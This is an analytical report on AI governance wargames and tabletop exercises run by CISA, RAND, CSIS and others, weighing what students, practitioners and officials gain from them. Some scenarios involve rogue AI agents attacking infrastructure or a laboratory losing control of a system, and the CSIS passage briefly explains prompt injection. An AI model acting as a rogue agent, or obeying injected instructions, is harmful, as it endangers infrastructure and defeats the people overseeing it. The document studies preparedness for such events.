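Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that the game can greatly change players' beliefs. In their experience, players become more willing to discuss the possibility that AI will transform society, which can seem too speculative for a professional setting. They also become less sure that good intentions will lead to good results, and pay more attention to cybersecurity and computing power. In the first rounds, especially in games played before ChatGPT appeared, players tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms. By the end, they were usually more worried about catastrophe.

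These are, as stated in the study, the facilitators' impressions from talking to players during and immediately after the games. In the preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues refer to a forthcoming evaluation of the participants by Mani and others. Lara Mani also helped design the online version, so the evaluation would not be fully independent. It uses surveys and interviews. When the journal version came out in February 2025, the evaluation was still to be published "in due course", and it does not seem to have appeared since. The evaluation would be the most useful addition to the evidence on what people learn from AI simulations, especially if it followed players for several months.

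Baranowski and Weir warn, in a review cited by Clark and Scherpereel, that students can come out of a simulation with new attitudes and hardly any new knowledge. Players who finish Intelligence Rising more worried about a fast and dangerous race have responded as its designers hoped, and they may be right to worry. But even a survey that found a large change in their beliefs would not show that they understood the subject better.

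Students are probably more likely than other players to mistake what happens in the game for fact. If a facilitator decides too easily that a president may take over a company, an official who has dealt with Congress can object, but most students don't know enough to do so and may leave with a mistaken idea of American law. Facilitators can reduce this risk in the debrief by going through the main events and saying which came from known facts, which from the rules and which from a roll of the dice.

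### The case for concentrating on students

One reason to include students is that university courses can reach many people. The EU simulation has run for 30 years, so if about 150 students took part each year, it has reached about 4,500 people. If a typical group for Intelligence Rising had ten players, its 38 games for existing groups reached about 380 people in nearly four years. A university that made an AI simulation part of a regular course could soon reach more people than that, without having to recruit anyone. Students could also try out new games before busier people play them.

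Students also benefit from being able to play more than once. Craig and colleagues describe a class in which the leaders of the majority party brought a popular bill to the floor without first agreeing on how to limit debate. The teachers had covered this in lectures, but the leaders did not see why it mattered until amendments and speeches took up nearly an hour. They came to the next meeting with an agreement, and the session went smoothly.

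AI simulations rarely give players this second chance. The 43 games averaged roughly four and a half hours each, and players spend part of that time learning the rules. In the training-camp game, the player in charge of Alphabet wanted to do his most sensitive research in secret but did not understand how secret actions worked, so he did it openly, and China attacked. In a second game, he could have found out whether his strategy was bad or he had just misunderstood the rules.

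Students may also go on to work in government or at AI companies, some of them soon. One of Craig and colleagues' students became a speechwriter for a state governor after his second year at university. Another, who had studied philosophy and been interested mainly in Chinese politics, took more courses on American policymaking after the simulation and looked for an internship in politics. These are only anecdotes, as Craig and colleagues say, but they show how a simulation could affect a career by letting students try a kind of work they might never have considered.

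Finally, some players could become facilitators, since they already know the rules. Three facilitators ran only about eleven games a year between them, which limits how far the project can grow. The game's owners have been adding facilitators since 2023. Some players have also made their own versions. One has four teams with secret goals and needs only one to three organisers, who write new events after every round. Members of a student society and a local effective altruism group in Delft helped to test it. A game like this is cheap and easy to copy, but its content depends on how much the organisers know about AI and politics.

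### Delay and self-selection

The case for including students is weakest on the time they need to gain authority. In Intelligence Rising, the world is often close to collapse by the fourth round, eight years into the game's timeline. A student who plays at 21 would be 29 by then. If AI advances as fast as it does in the game, other people will make the most important decisions before today's students are senior enough to do so. If AI advances more slowly, the students will have time to reach those positions, but they will have to remember what they learned in one afternoon twenty years earlier, and the studies of retention cover months at most.

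The delay matters less if students can be useful before they are in charge. People in their twenties write briefings for ministers and build AI systems, and a junior adviser who knows what questions to ask in a crisis may affect what happens. It therefore makes sense to teach students how institutions work and how agreements fail, which will probably stay relevant long after the details of a particular scenario are out of date. For example, the designers of Intelligence Rising concentrated on large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but by 2025 they acknowledged that small start-ups had produced many of the leading AI systems.

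Self-selection makes it harder to tell whether simulations change careers. All five conference games were held at events of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who already work on AI risk. Those games had 20 to 60 players each, or 100 to 300 in total, which is a large share of everyone who has played. If many of these players later work in AI governance, they might have done so without the game.

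People who attend a public event on AI risk may already be very concerned about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who answered polls before and after a lecture at Harvard. Before the lecture, their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was between 40% and 60%, and 93% agreed that reducing this risk should be a global priority. Afterwards, the median estimate was between 60% and 80%. The 25 people from universities gave similar answers to everyone else. This was a lecture rather than a simulation, but an organiser who advertises a game about AI catastrophe should expect a similarly concerned audience.

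A simulation can do little to raise awareness among players who have already made up their minds, and it may only make them more certain of what they believe. Clark and Scherpereel's results suggest that it would do more to change the attitudes of undecided students, who are more likely to be in an ordinary course on public policy or law than in an AI safety club.

Having players who are already interested also has advantages. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that as players' knowledge of AI risk grew over the years, the games focused more on the difficult parts of racing and cooperation. People training for jobs in AI governance are also much more likely to get one. A simulation for them should aim to improve judgement and practical skills, since they do not need persuading that the subject is important.

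A training programme with more qualified applicants than places could test whether playing in a simulation affects careers. It could choose players by lottery, then compare what those who played and those who missed out are doing five years later. Both groups would have been interested enough to apply, so a clear difference between them would be much better evidence than a list of successful former players.

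## What do working practitioners gain from taking part?

Practitioners can use what a simulation teaches them immediately, because they already brief ministers, run security teams and answer emergency calls, while students may have to wait years. Practitioners also know how their procedures work in practice, which may be quite different from what the manual says, and they will carry out the response if a real incident happens.

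Practitioners can also change a lot without a minister's decision. Suppose an exercise shows that an engineer on the night shift cannot disconnect a compromised AI system until a vice president wakes up and approves it. The head of security could probably change that rule within a week. But if the company is afraid to tell the government about an attack because its customers might sue, she would need the company's lawyers, and perhaps a new law, to solve the problem.

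Company executives may face different questions from practitioners. In April 2026, the US Army brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon and asked them which existing AI tools could help defend its networks, according to EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. That question is mainly about what the Army should adopt, whereas practitioners can work through who does what in the first hour of an attack.

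Practitioners may leave an exercise with new contacts, a gap to fix in a procedure or different beliefs about AI. Each gain needs its own evidence. Contacts matter if people use them in a later incident. The best way to document a gap is to compare the procedure before and after the exercise. Detecting a change in beliefs requires asking the players the same questions before and after the exercise.

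### CISA's two exercises

Two exercises that the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran in 2024 have the clearest link to a written procedure. The first was a four-hour session in June at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. CISA described it as the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on responding to AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists took part, from companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, and government bodies including the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which plans with companies and other governments, organised the exercise.

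CISA kept the scenario private at the time, as is standard for tabletop exercises, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. It later published the scenario on its website. Players faced a cybersecurity incident that involved an AI-enabled system and developed in several stages. They worked through how their organisations would share information and coordinate a response, so they seem to have represented their own employers, unlike the players in Intelligence Rising.

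CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists four main objectives for the two exercises:

- explore what information organisations could share about incidents involving AI-enabled systems
- examine how companies respond to an AI incident with several stages
- find ways to improve the response plans of companies and government
- assess what government, industry and international participants need from one another.

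CISA also wanted material for a playbook, a guide to how companies and government should work together on AI security incidents. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second exercise, where the players tested a draft. They included companies that build AI and operators of critical infrastructure that were starting to use it. A fair test needed both groups, because a model's developer may understand how an attacker could tamper with it, but an electricity company knows what stops working if the model is switched off.

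In Bartels's terms, the first exercise was mostly system exploration and the second was closer to an evaluation game. This order makes sense because the first group could help CISA decide what a procedure should cover, and the second could then find where the draft was unclear or unworkable.

### How much of the playbook came from the players?

CISA published the playbook in January 2025. According to CISA, it tells partners how to share information voluntarily about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and explains what the agency may do with that information. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said that the insights of about 150 specialists from the two exercises had shaped it. Cisco's *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts* similarly claims that the second exercise helped make the playbook practical.

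These claims are plausible but hard to check. CISA does not identify in its announcements any passage that changed because of something a player said or did, and an outsider would need the draft to find one. Ten companies praised the first exercise in statements, but none mentioned a problem it revealed. CISA issued the statements the day after the exercise, before anyone had time to change a procedure.

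CISA had already chosen the playbook's subject when it announced the first exercise. It said then that the playbook would help government, industry and international partners coordinate their responses. The match between the playbook's subject and the exercises' objectives shows that CISA carried out its plan, and the players may have affected only the details.

One visible change is the title. In June 2024 CISA was planning an "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook", but it published an "AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook", which covers vulnerabilities as well as incidents. CISA does not give a reason for the change. Players may have pointed out that they would want to warn each other about a weakness before anyone exploited it, but the change could equally have come from an editor.

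*Thoughts*, a blog post by josephtlucas, is more informative than the official statements. The blogger, who works on AI security and seems to have taken part in one of the exercises, thought that CISA had run it very well and should do more, but that "information sharing" was too broad a problem. A cloud provider, a seller of security products and the Department of Justice hold different information and face different risks when they share it. A company may also be sharing with its competitors, customers and suppliers. The blogger suspected that companies may hold back mainly because they think sharing is too risky, rather than because they have no way to do it.

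If so, a guide to sharing can solve only part of the problem. A company that knows what CISA may do with a report has one less reason to withhold it. But the playbook is a single guide for developers, suppliers and users of AI, and the blogger found it hard to imagine one protocol to suit everyone.

Practitioners also disagreed about whether AI incidents need a separate procedure. Participants in the first exercise told Axios that an attack on an AI-enabled system would require a different playbook from a typical hack. The blogger's first impression was that existing procedures could adapt, even if AI made everything happen faster.

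A later CISA alert partly supports the blogger's view. In the November 2026 alert, reported in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA said that attackers with AI agents were using familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but faster and against more targets. However, the alert concerned attacks that used AI, while the CISA exercises dealt with incidents in AI-enabled systems. A company whose model has been tampered with may still face problems that an ordinary cybersecurity plan does not cover.

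A procedure can be useless simply because it is too slow. The same article cites research by the security company Elastic, which found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. If staff need half an hour to reach the one person allowed to disconnect a system, they will usually be too late. CISA now urges organisations to practise their response plans regularly and to name the people authorised to contain an attack. A timed tabletop exercise would quickly show whether a team has done this, and the team could often fix the problem itself.

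### Contacts, and how long they last

Clayton Romans, an associate director at JCDC, told Axios that the first exercise helped CISA and companies work out whom to contact at each other's organisations during an AI incident. Romans speaks as an organiser, but his claim is modest, and people who spend four hours discussing how they would respond together probably do learn who does what. Nobody has published evidence that participants used these contacts in a real incident.

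Many of the people on the government's side have since left. In July 2025, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the number of JCDC contractors from one firm had fallen from more than 100 to 10 because the government had not renewed the contract in time. The figures came from unnamed sources. JCDC had only a small permanent staff and relied on contractors to arrange meetings and manage its relationships with other agencies.

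The cuts went well beyond JCDC. According to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 and had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left that year. An industry source told Axios that companies now found it harder to know whom to share threat information with, which Romans thought the exercise had helped to clear up.

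In CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*, another industry source said they used to meet top CISA officials regularly but could no longer get a response. These anonymous complaints are about CISA in general, so they do not prove that the contacts from 2024 are lost, but it would be surprising if most of them had survived.

The legal basis for sharing has also been unstable. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some legal risks when they share information about threats with the government or each other. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), the law lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again early in 2026. Congress then extended it to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports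 that 35 business associations asked Congress in November to extend the law until 2035. If it lapses again, a company's lawyers may forbid its security team from making a call to CISA that the team has rehearsed.

The government has also added a new channel, a Treasury AI cybersecurity clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which brings companies and infrastructure operators together with government agencies to find and patch vulnerabilities. The playbook predates Gold Eagle, so it doesn't cover when a company should go there rather than to CISA. CISA promised to update the playbook regularly but doesn't seem to have published a revised edition.

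MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports that CISA has added more than 200 people and expects to hire over 400 more, after losing nearly 1,000 since January 2025. Few of the new staff are likely to know the people who met in Reston, and another exercise would be a cheap way to introduce them. The contacts would last longer if everyone wrote down a duty desk or job title as well as a name.

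CISA has more exercises planned. MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises* reports that CISA's acting director said in October 2026 that a tabletop programme for infrastructure operators was nearly ready. The programme will help operators practise isolating compromised systems and restoring essential services after any kind of cyberattack. That practice could also help in an AI incident, but it would not rebuild the links between CISA and AI companies.

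### Finding gaps without a playbook

The second CISA exercise gave players a document to criticise. Other organisers have brought practitioners together to discuss AI threats without saying which procedure, if any, they were testing.

On 30 January 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, held an exercise for emergency services with Fairfax County in Virginia. The group's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025) says that participants came from public safety agencies, federal agencies and national associations. They heard presentations on how AI was likely to improve, then discussed scenarios in which people used existing AI tools to delay emergency responses, shut down services or damage public trust in first responders. The organisers focused on threats they expected within 6 to 12 months.

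Practitioners are useful in a simulation because they know things about their work that an AI researcher would have to guess. In a scenario where AI-generated voices flood a 911 call centre with false reports of fires, a dispatcher would know how many calls the centre could handle and whether the rules allowed her to ignore a suspicious one. She might also know that the backup centre uses the same phone system and would fail at the same time.

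The Center for AI Policy says that participants sought to address gaps in preparedness, but it does not say what those gaps were, how many people attended or whether any agency changed a procedure afterwards. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, called the discussions a wake-up call and said that the threat from AI was outpacing preparedness. He may be right, but his organisation campaigns for government action on AI risks, so his conclusion needs independent support.

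Organisers can have good reasons to keep the details private, since a public list of weaknesses in a 911 system would help attackers. But they could still publish how many gaps players found and, six months later, how many the agencies had fixed. Even those two figures would be better evidence than any of these organisers has provided.

It is less clear whether any practitioners played in the Institute for Security and Technology's April 2025 simulation. The symposium's audience came from government, industry, universities and think tanks. Some security specialists probably took part, but the institute does not say how many. Players took the roles of bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. They began with ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. Later they saw signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure,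 and learned that China might have developed AGI.

One attendee, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies. Players in RAND's cyberattack exercises had reached a similar view of the government's plans. Their opinion carries more weight because some of them had held senior government posts. Huang, as a visitor to a symposium, may not know what plans the CIA has, and the agency would be unlikely to tell him if he were wrong.

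Writing a plan for every possible threat also seemed impossible to Huang. That is probably true, but many crises would need some of the same preparations. Someone has to check whether the intelligence is reliable, contact the laboratory and decide whether to shut down a system. Practitioners could settle much of this in advance without predicting which crisis will come. The institute plans to apply what it learned to its research on loss of control and human oversight. That may be valuable, but the institute does not report that any agency has changed its procedures.

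### Do practitioners change their minds about AI?

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, runs a five-hour game for a different purpose. Its players, who include AI researchers, explore how governments, companies and AI systems might behave as AI becomes extremely capable. Because a researcher who plays a president has no procedure of her own to test, she is more likely to gain a new idea of how other people might respond to the technology she works on.

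A player's own account, such as the one by former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, can show how the game affected that player. It is much weaker evidence of how the game affected the other players, and people are more likely to write about a game that impressed them. As with students, practitioners who volunteer may already have been worried about AI.

AI researchers should be harder to mislead about the technology. If a facilitator announces that a company has trained a much better model in a week, a researcher can ask where the computing power came from. But she may know no more than a student about a president's powers, and her expertise in AI could make her too confident about them.

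The evidence from the CISA exercises about participants' beliefs is only anecdotal. Kyle Wilhoit of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Axios that the first exercise had helped identify potential new threats, but the blogger still doubted that AI incidents were very different from other cybersecurity incidents. An expert who leaves with the same opinion may still have benefited from the four hours by finding a fault in his company's response plan.

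An organiser who wants to change players' beliefs could give them a short questionnaire before the game and another six months later. The second should also cover what they have done differently at work, because a researcher who is more worried about AI but works exactly as before has gained little that could help in a crisis.

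## What happens when senior officials and lab leaders play?

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila ran exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. One of the main issues was whether the government should act against a company it had funded. Ministers have to make that decision, whereas a head of security can change the rule about who may disconnect an AI system at night.

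### Acting against a national AI champion

In the first turn, the players could still put pressure on the developer of FlowGPT, the state-backed model behind the cyberattacks, but they first had to agree that they were in a crisis. Shamir and colleagues report that, instead of responding, the players spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis or a more routine operational problem.

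If the cabinet acted against the developer, it would also have to admit that its own governance had failed, and it would harm a company it had publicly supported as a strategic asset. Players could not easily tell whether acting was worth these consequences, because they had no trustworthy information about FlowGPT's risks beyond what the developer chose to share.

The open-weight competitor in the second turn raised new problems. Players' ideas for protecting critical infrastructure included restricting access to the AI model and simulating attacks on vulnerable systems. They also debated whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or with many countries, including potential adversaries. A small group is better at keeping secrets, but criminals can also download an open-weight model in countries outside the group.

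Shamir and colleagues list six priorities that came out of the discussions:

- Governments should agree in advance on what turns an AI incident into a national crisis.
- National agencies should review how exposed government systems and infrastructure are to AI-enabled attacks. Without such a review, players could not decide what to protect first.
- Governments need their own technical staff to evaluate AI risks.
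- In a crisis, they should give specific, practical information to those most at risk. Players found this more useful than broad warnings or silence.
- Countries need arrangements for cooperation that they can activate quickly, since negotiations during the crisis were too slow.
- Developers should give governments information in a structured way, and governments can use public funding and procurement to obtain it.

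The last of these would have helped with FlowGPT, because a government that pays for a model can insist on seeing the test results. It would have helped much less with the competing model, whose developer may never have wanted the government's money.

### Findings that repeat the scenario

The players' call for independent evaluation is hard to interpret because the organisers wrote a scenario in which the government had no reliable assessment of the model. Players were likely to ask for one in that situation, and their request doesn't show whether real governments have adequate assessments.

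The scenario may well be realistic, but to find out, someone would have to check how many evaluators each government employs and what access they have to companies' models. The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models, so it has an interest in the conclusion that governments should be able to test them.

The organisers could learn more by giving some groups an independent report that confirmed the danger from FlowGPT. If those groups acted against the developer much sooner, the others probably hesitated because they lacked an assessment. But the groups with the report might hesitate just as long because the state had staked its reputation on the company. In that case, better evaluation would not solve the government's main problem.

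The players' delay in deciding whether there was a crisis is more informative. They could have declared a national emergency straight away, but argued about it instead. Similar results across all three sessions suggest that the difficulty is not limited to one country's officials, but because the sessions used the same scenario, they do not show that thresholds would matter as much in a different crisis.

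The players' jobs also affect how much weight their views deserve. Shamir and colleagues describe them as senior government policymakers who played cabinet members, so most were probably acting above their real rank. Such officials know from experience how agencies argue over who is in charge, but they can only guess how much political damage a cabinet member would accept.

### Who played in RAND's Infinite Potential games

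RAND's Infinite Potential is a series of "Day After" exercises on advanced AI. Girven reports that the team ran 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that comes to about 700 player slots, or 13 to 14 players per session, though some people may have played more than once.

These numbers are large for AI governance simulations, but they do not show how many senior officials took part. The table summarizes what is known about the main groups of games. The details for Cyber Surprise come from *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's findings, and the rest come from RAND's own publications.

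| Scenario | Games | Players | Who they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency: rogue AI agents launch a cyberattack | 4 | 50 | 17 current or former officials, 33 analysts |
| Viral Uplift: an AI-generated virus escapes | 10 | 119 | Senior officials, analysts and subject experts, with no count for each |
| Societal Warfare: China exploits anger about AI | 7 | No total given | Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers |
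| Cyber Surprise: China gains a powerful cyber AI | 6 | No total given | RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior officials |
| Five scenarios reported together | 26 | No total given | No description given |

Only the Robot Insurgency figures allow a proper count of officials. Eleven of the 17 current or former officials played in the fourth session, and the remaining six were among the 39 players in the other three.

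These figures do not separate serving from former officials, but Smith and colleagues say that most of the serving officials were civil servants, with some political appointees and military officers. Some were mid-level practitioners rather than senior decision-makers. The former officials included deputy secretaries, who rank just below cabinet members.

RAND also recruited people with an interest in AI. It began with officials whose current or most recent office worked on AI policy, then added agencies that advanced AI might affect. Later it invited people who had shown an interest in the subject or whom other invitees had recommended. Smith and colleagues sensibly wanted a mixture of technical experts and other policymakers, but in a real crisis the Treasury Secretary would attend because of her job, even if she had never thought about rogue AI agents.

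Shenk and colleagues list senior government officials first among the 119 participants in the ten biological games, but officials may have been a minority. If the mix was like that of Robot Insurgency, about 40 of the 119 were current or former officials of any rank. This is a very uncertain guess, because the mix varied so much between the four Robot Insurgency sessions.

*Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (Arnold, Doll and colleagues, 2026) describes societal-conflict games whose players included former federal officials and law students. It mentions no serving federal officials. All the players took the roles of members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, so the results show what a mixed group thinks senior officials should do, which may differ from what serving officials would do.

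RAND used five quite different scenarios in the 26 games between June 2025 and February 2026, though the games are sometimes treated as being about losing control of AI. Two scenarios were about energy, in Europe and on the Korean Peninsula. The other three were Business and Civil Society, Remote Control and Cyber Surprise. The 26 games may include the six cyber games in the table, so adding the rows together could count those six twice.

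### What the players asked for

The demand for quick attribution in the Robot Insurgency games also partly reflects the scenario's design, since the organisers withheld the attacker's identity until the second turn. The players' other requests are more informative.

Players in every session wanted to shut down infected machines, such as robots and autonomous vehicles, but doubted that the government could do so selectively. They did not know which systems were in use or who could switch them off. Many of the machines might have come from abroad, so the government would need help from foreign manufacturers as well as American ones. When two groups considered what the government could have done beforehand, they discussed building shutdown switches into the machines but worried about security and civil rights. An attacker might take over a switch, for example, or a government might misuse it.

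Players also didn't know which infrastructure to protect first. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which was too general to help them decide what to unplug. This seems to be a gap in the players' real knowledge rather than something the organisers withheld. An official who discovers it in a game could ask her department for a better list afterwards.

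Some measures appealed to players regardless of who was responsible for the attack. These included strengthening the defences of military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses. They are good candidates for early work because a government can benefit from them without correctly predicting the culprit.

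Smith and colleagues report that some of these concerns came up in all four sessions, including the fourth group's, which was made up entirely of current and former officials. These shared concerns include the identity of the attacker, the risk of further attacks and the difficulty of a selective shutdown. Other concerns, such as how the public would react, came up in only two sessions. Smith and colleagues do not say which two, so we cannot tell whether the officials raised the public's reaction or only the analysts did.

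In the biological games, players debated whether AI only worsens existing biological threats or changes them completely, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. That is reasonable after an accidental release has caused a pandemic, but the scenario made early warning look especially valuable. Players might have ranked intelligence work first if the game had begun with police finding a suspect's laptop.

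The societal-conflict games began with a Chinese information campaign that exploited Americans' fears about AI and jobs, and later moved to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players had trouble telling protest from foreign interference. They also noticed that state and local officials might face the problem first, without clear communication from federal agencies. Both points seem useful for planning.

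Arnold and colleagues also report that players attributed the Chinese campaign's success to its targets' existing distrust of the government and AI companies, rather than to convincing messages. However, the organisers wrote the scenario, and no members of the public took part. The players' explanation may be correct, but testing it would require studying real audiences.

RAND's way of collecting findings also affects what it finds. Its notetakers listen for playbooks, or response plans, that players request or that their discussion implies, while Arnold and colleagues' notetakers filled in a standard template. RAND's approach makes it likely that groups facing very different crises will all seem to want playbooks, so the content of the plans they want is better evidence than the demand for them.

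### Willingness to escalate

The most worrying result comes from Cyber Surprise, a scenario in which American intelligence learns that China has an AI system, LING MAO, that can find and repair weaknesses in software. The United States then begins to lose its secret access to Chinese networks as China patches them. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telecommunications companies, and Taiwan suffers serious disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence points to China but is not conclusive.

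Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system, or to use the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Some suggested stealing the model. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it". They accepted the risks of such actions although they knew little about the system's abilities or how far comparable American models had progressed.

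The organisers created much of this pressure by taking the access away. The result still shows that people who know about security can find an early attack attractive under those conditions. It is weaker evidence of how a serving president's advisers would act, because most of the players may have been analysts and the only officials mentioned are former ones. Players may also take more risks because they will not have to explain a failed attack to Congress. Running the game again with stable American access would show how much of the aggression came from the fear of losing it.

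### Members of Congress play

The participants are much easier to identify in a game that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held in July 2026. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* names five members of the House of Representatives who took part: Republicans Eli Crane, Michael Guest and Michael McCaul, and Democrats Shri Thanedar and Pablo José Hernández. Other players were members and staff of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China.

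In the scenario, set in the summer of 2027, China began a huge military exercise around Taiwan, and American officials could not tell whether it was trying to intimidate the island, blockade it or prepare an invasion. Players then learned that Chinese hackers appeared to be targeting the ports, railways and airports that the United States would need to move its forces. Some attacks caused immediate disruption, while others seemed meant to give the hackers access they could use later.

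AI was only one part of this crisis. Attackers used it in connection with stolen passwords and other credentials, interference with systems that plan deliveries and routes, and a misinformation campaign. In the last attack, they tried a prompt injection, which hides instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system obeys the attacker. Players had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the companies that own them, and whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse.

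CSIS asked reporters to leave before play started so that the lawmakers and their staff could speak more candidly. Defense One therefore describes the scenario but not what anyone decided. Before the game, McCaul said that cyberattacks would lead the way in any war and estimated that China was three to five months behind the United States in AI. He already held these views when he arrived, so they cannot be counted as lessons from the exercise.

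In the game, members of Congress also make decisions they do not make at work, such as which port to defend during an attack or whether to order troops to the Pacific. In their jobs, they can pay for stronger defences, change the law on what companies must report, and question the officials responsible. To match the game to those jobs, an organiser could add a final turn in which the committees had to agree on a bill or a budget.

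### What players at MIT said they had learned

Few organizers of AI exercises have asked their senior players afterwards what they gained. Barringer and Whaley (1965) asked this about games on international crises. For *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, they contacted everyone who had played in nine exercises at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology since 1958. Of the 148 players, 82 responded. Some had last played six years earlier.

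Barringer and Whaley call all 148 "senior participants", but nine were students. About two thirds of respondents worked mainly in research or teaching, and the rest in policy or staff jobs. Only one member of the president's staff had played, and that person did not respond. The survey is therefore better evidence about experts and practitioners than about the people who make final decisions.

Of the 82 respondents, 57 reported learning something. About 40% named a lesson about planning foreign policy, and 38% named one about managing crises. Among the 34 who worked in policy, 19 could give an example of the games' practical value in that work, and 15 could not. These figures are encouraging given how briefly most people had played.

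Barringer and Whaley concluded that players mostly became more aware of things they already knew. For example, a diplomat may know that messages between governments go astray, but take the problem more seriously after a game in which a lost message nearly starts a war. If the same is true of AI exercises, a minister who arrives knowing little about AI models will probably not leave understanding them well, but she may realise that she needs someone in the room who does.

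The players also rated the value of games for thirteen possible uses, from 0 ("valueless") to 6 ("uniquely valuable"). The table shows the average ratings for the three main kinds of use.

| Players' employer | Number rating | Teaching and training | Policy planning | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 33 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Defense Department | 24 | 4.23 | 4.21 | 3.8 |
| State Department | 5 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
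| Other government agencies | 6 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Private organisations | 12 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Everyone | 80 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

Players' ratings suggest that officials saw more value in games for planning policy than academics did. Barringer and Whaley went further and thought that each profession, apart from the mixed private group, valued games most for its own kind of work. Academics did put teaching first, and State Department players put policy planning first. But only five people from the State Department gave ratings, so one enthusiast could have changed the order, and Defence players rated training and policy planning almost equally.

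Among individual uses of the games, defence players gave their highest score, 4.9, to discovering unanticipated policy options. Players as a whole gave one of their lowest scores, 3.4, to working out how other countries would react, which fits the view that a game cannot predict a crisis. The five State Department players, however, gave that use 4.3. If senior officials today share their confidence, organisers should tell them that the choices made by the person playing China's leader do not predict what the real leader will do.

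Some experienced players at MIT thought that games had made them bolder. Of the 77 who answered a question about risk, 25 said they had taken more risks than they would normally expect to, 9 said fewer, and 43 noticed no difference. The results for aggression were similar. This is another reason to be cautious in interpreting the escalation in Cyber Surprise.

Critics of the MIT games worried about a more lasting effect, that a decision-maker who had played through one version of a crisis might expect the real one to go the same way. But 56 of 73 players thought that taking part would increase the number of options a decision-maker saw in a similar crisis, and only three thought it would reduce them.

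Barringer and Whaley checked whether playing narrows a person's thinking by asking everyone to predict events that had come up in the games. They found no significant differences between the predictions of people who had played the relevant game and those of everyone else, and took this to show that playing does not have that effect.

The samples are too small to be that reassuring. In one game, a civil war in Angola set off conflict across Africa. All eight of its players who answered thought this would be likely in reality, compared with 34 of the 62 other respondents. By a modern exact test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. In a game about Iran, American and Soviet forces both intervened. None of its eight players who answered expected that in reality, compared with 12 of the 60 other respondents. The games may have influenced some expectations, but in no consistent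 direction.

Senior officials who have played one AI simulation could therefore benefit from a second scenario with a different cause. Someone who has seen only FlowGPT may look for criminals misusing a model when the model itself is out of control. The second game can be short, as long as it makes the players give up their first explanation.

### Do the leaders of AI companies take part?

Many AI scenarios depend on what a company would do. In *Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), for instance, players respond when China announces a $200 billion project to reach AGI within a year and, at the same time, an American company says it already has AGI and asks Washington for immediate support. According to Girven, common themes in the six games were the need for credible technical verification and for a way to work with leading AI laboratories.

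A chief executive could add a lot to that discussion because she would know what evidence her company could show the government within a day, and what her lawyers or investors would try to withhold. She might also admit that the company could not verify its own claim that quickly. Officials can only guess at these things, as an AI researcher can only guess how a cabinet would treat the request.

There is little public evidence of lab leaders taking part. Girven lists "industry leaders" among the participants in RAND's games. On its page about the "Day After" AGI games, RAND claims that the centre has run hundreds of simulations to prepare policymakers, industry leaders and others. Neither source names any executives or gives the number who came from AI companies, and "industry leaders" could equally mean people who run banks or electricity companies.

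Readers can also confuse a player's role with their real job. Players in the Business and Civil Society games took on roles as business and civil society leaders, but that isn't evidence that any of them led a business. In the societal-conflict games, for example, law students played members of the National Security Council.

In spring 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, hosted a similar exercise with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. *AI National Security Scenarios* is based on that full day of scenario discussions among participants from government, universities and business. The Privy Council Office's involvement is clear evidence that a central government department took an interest, but "business" could mean a company's founder or a junior analyst.

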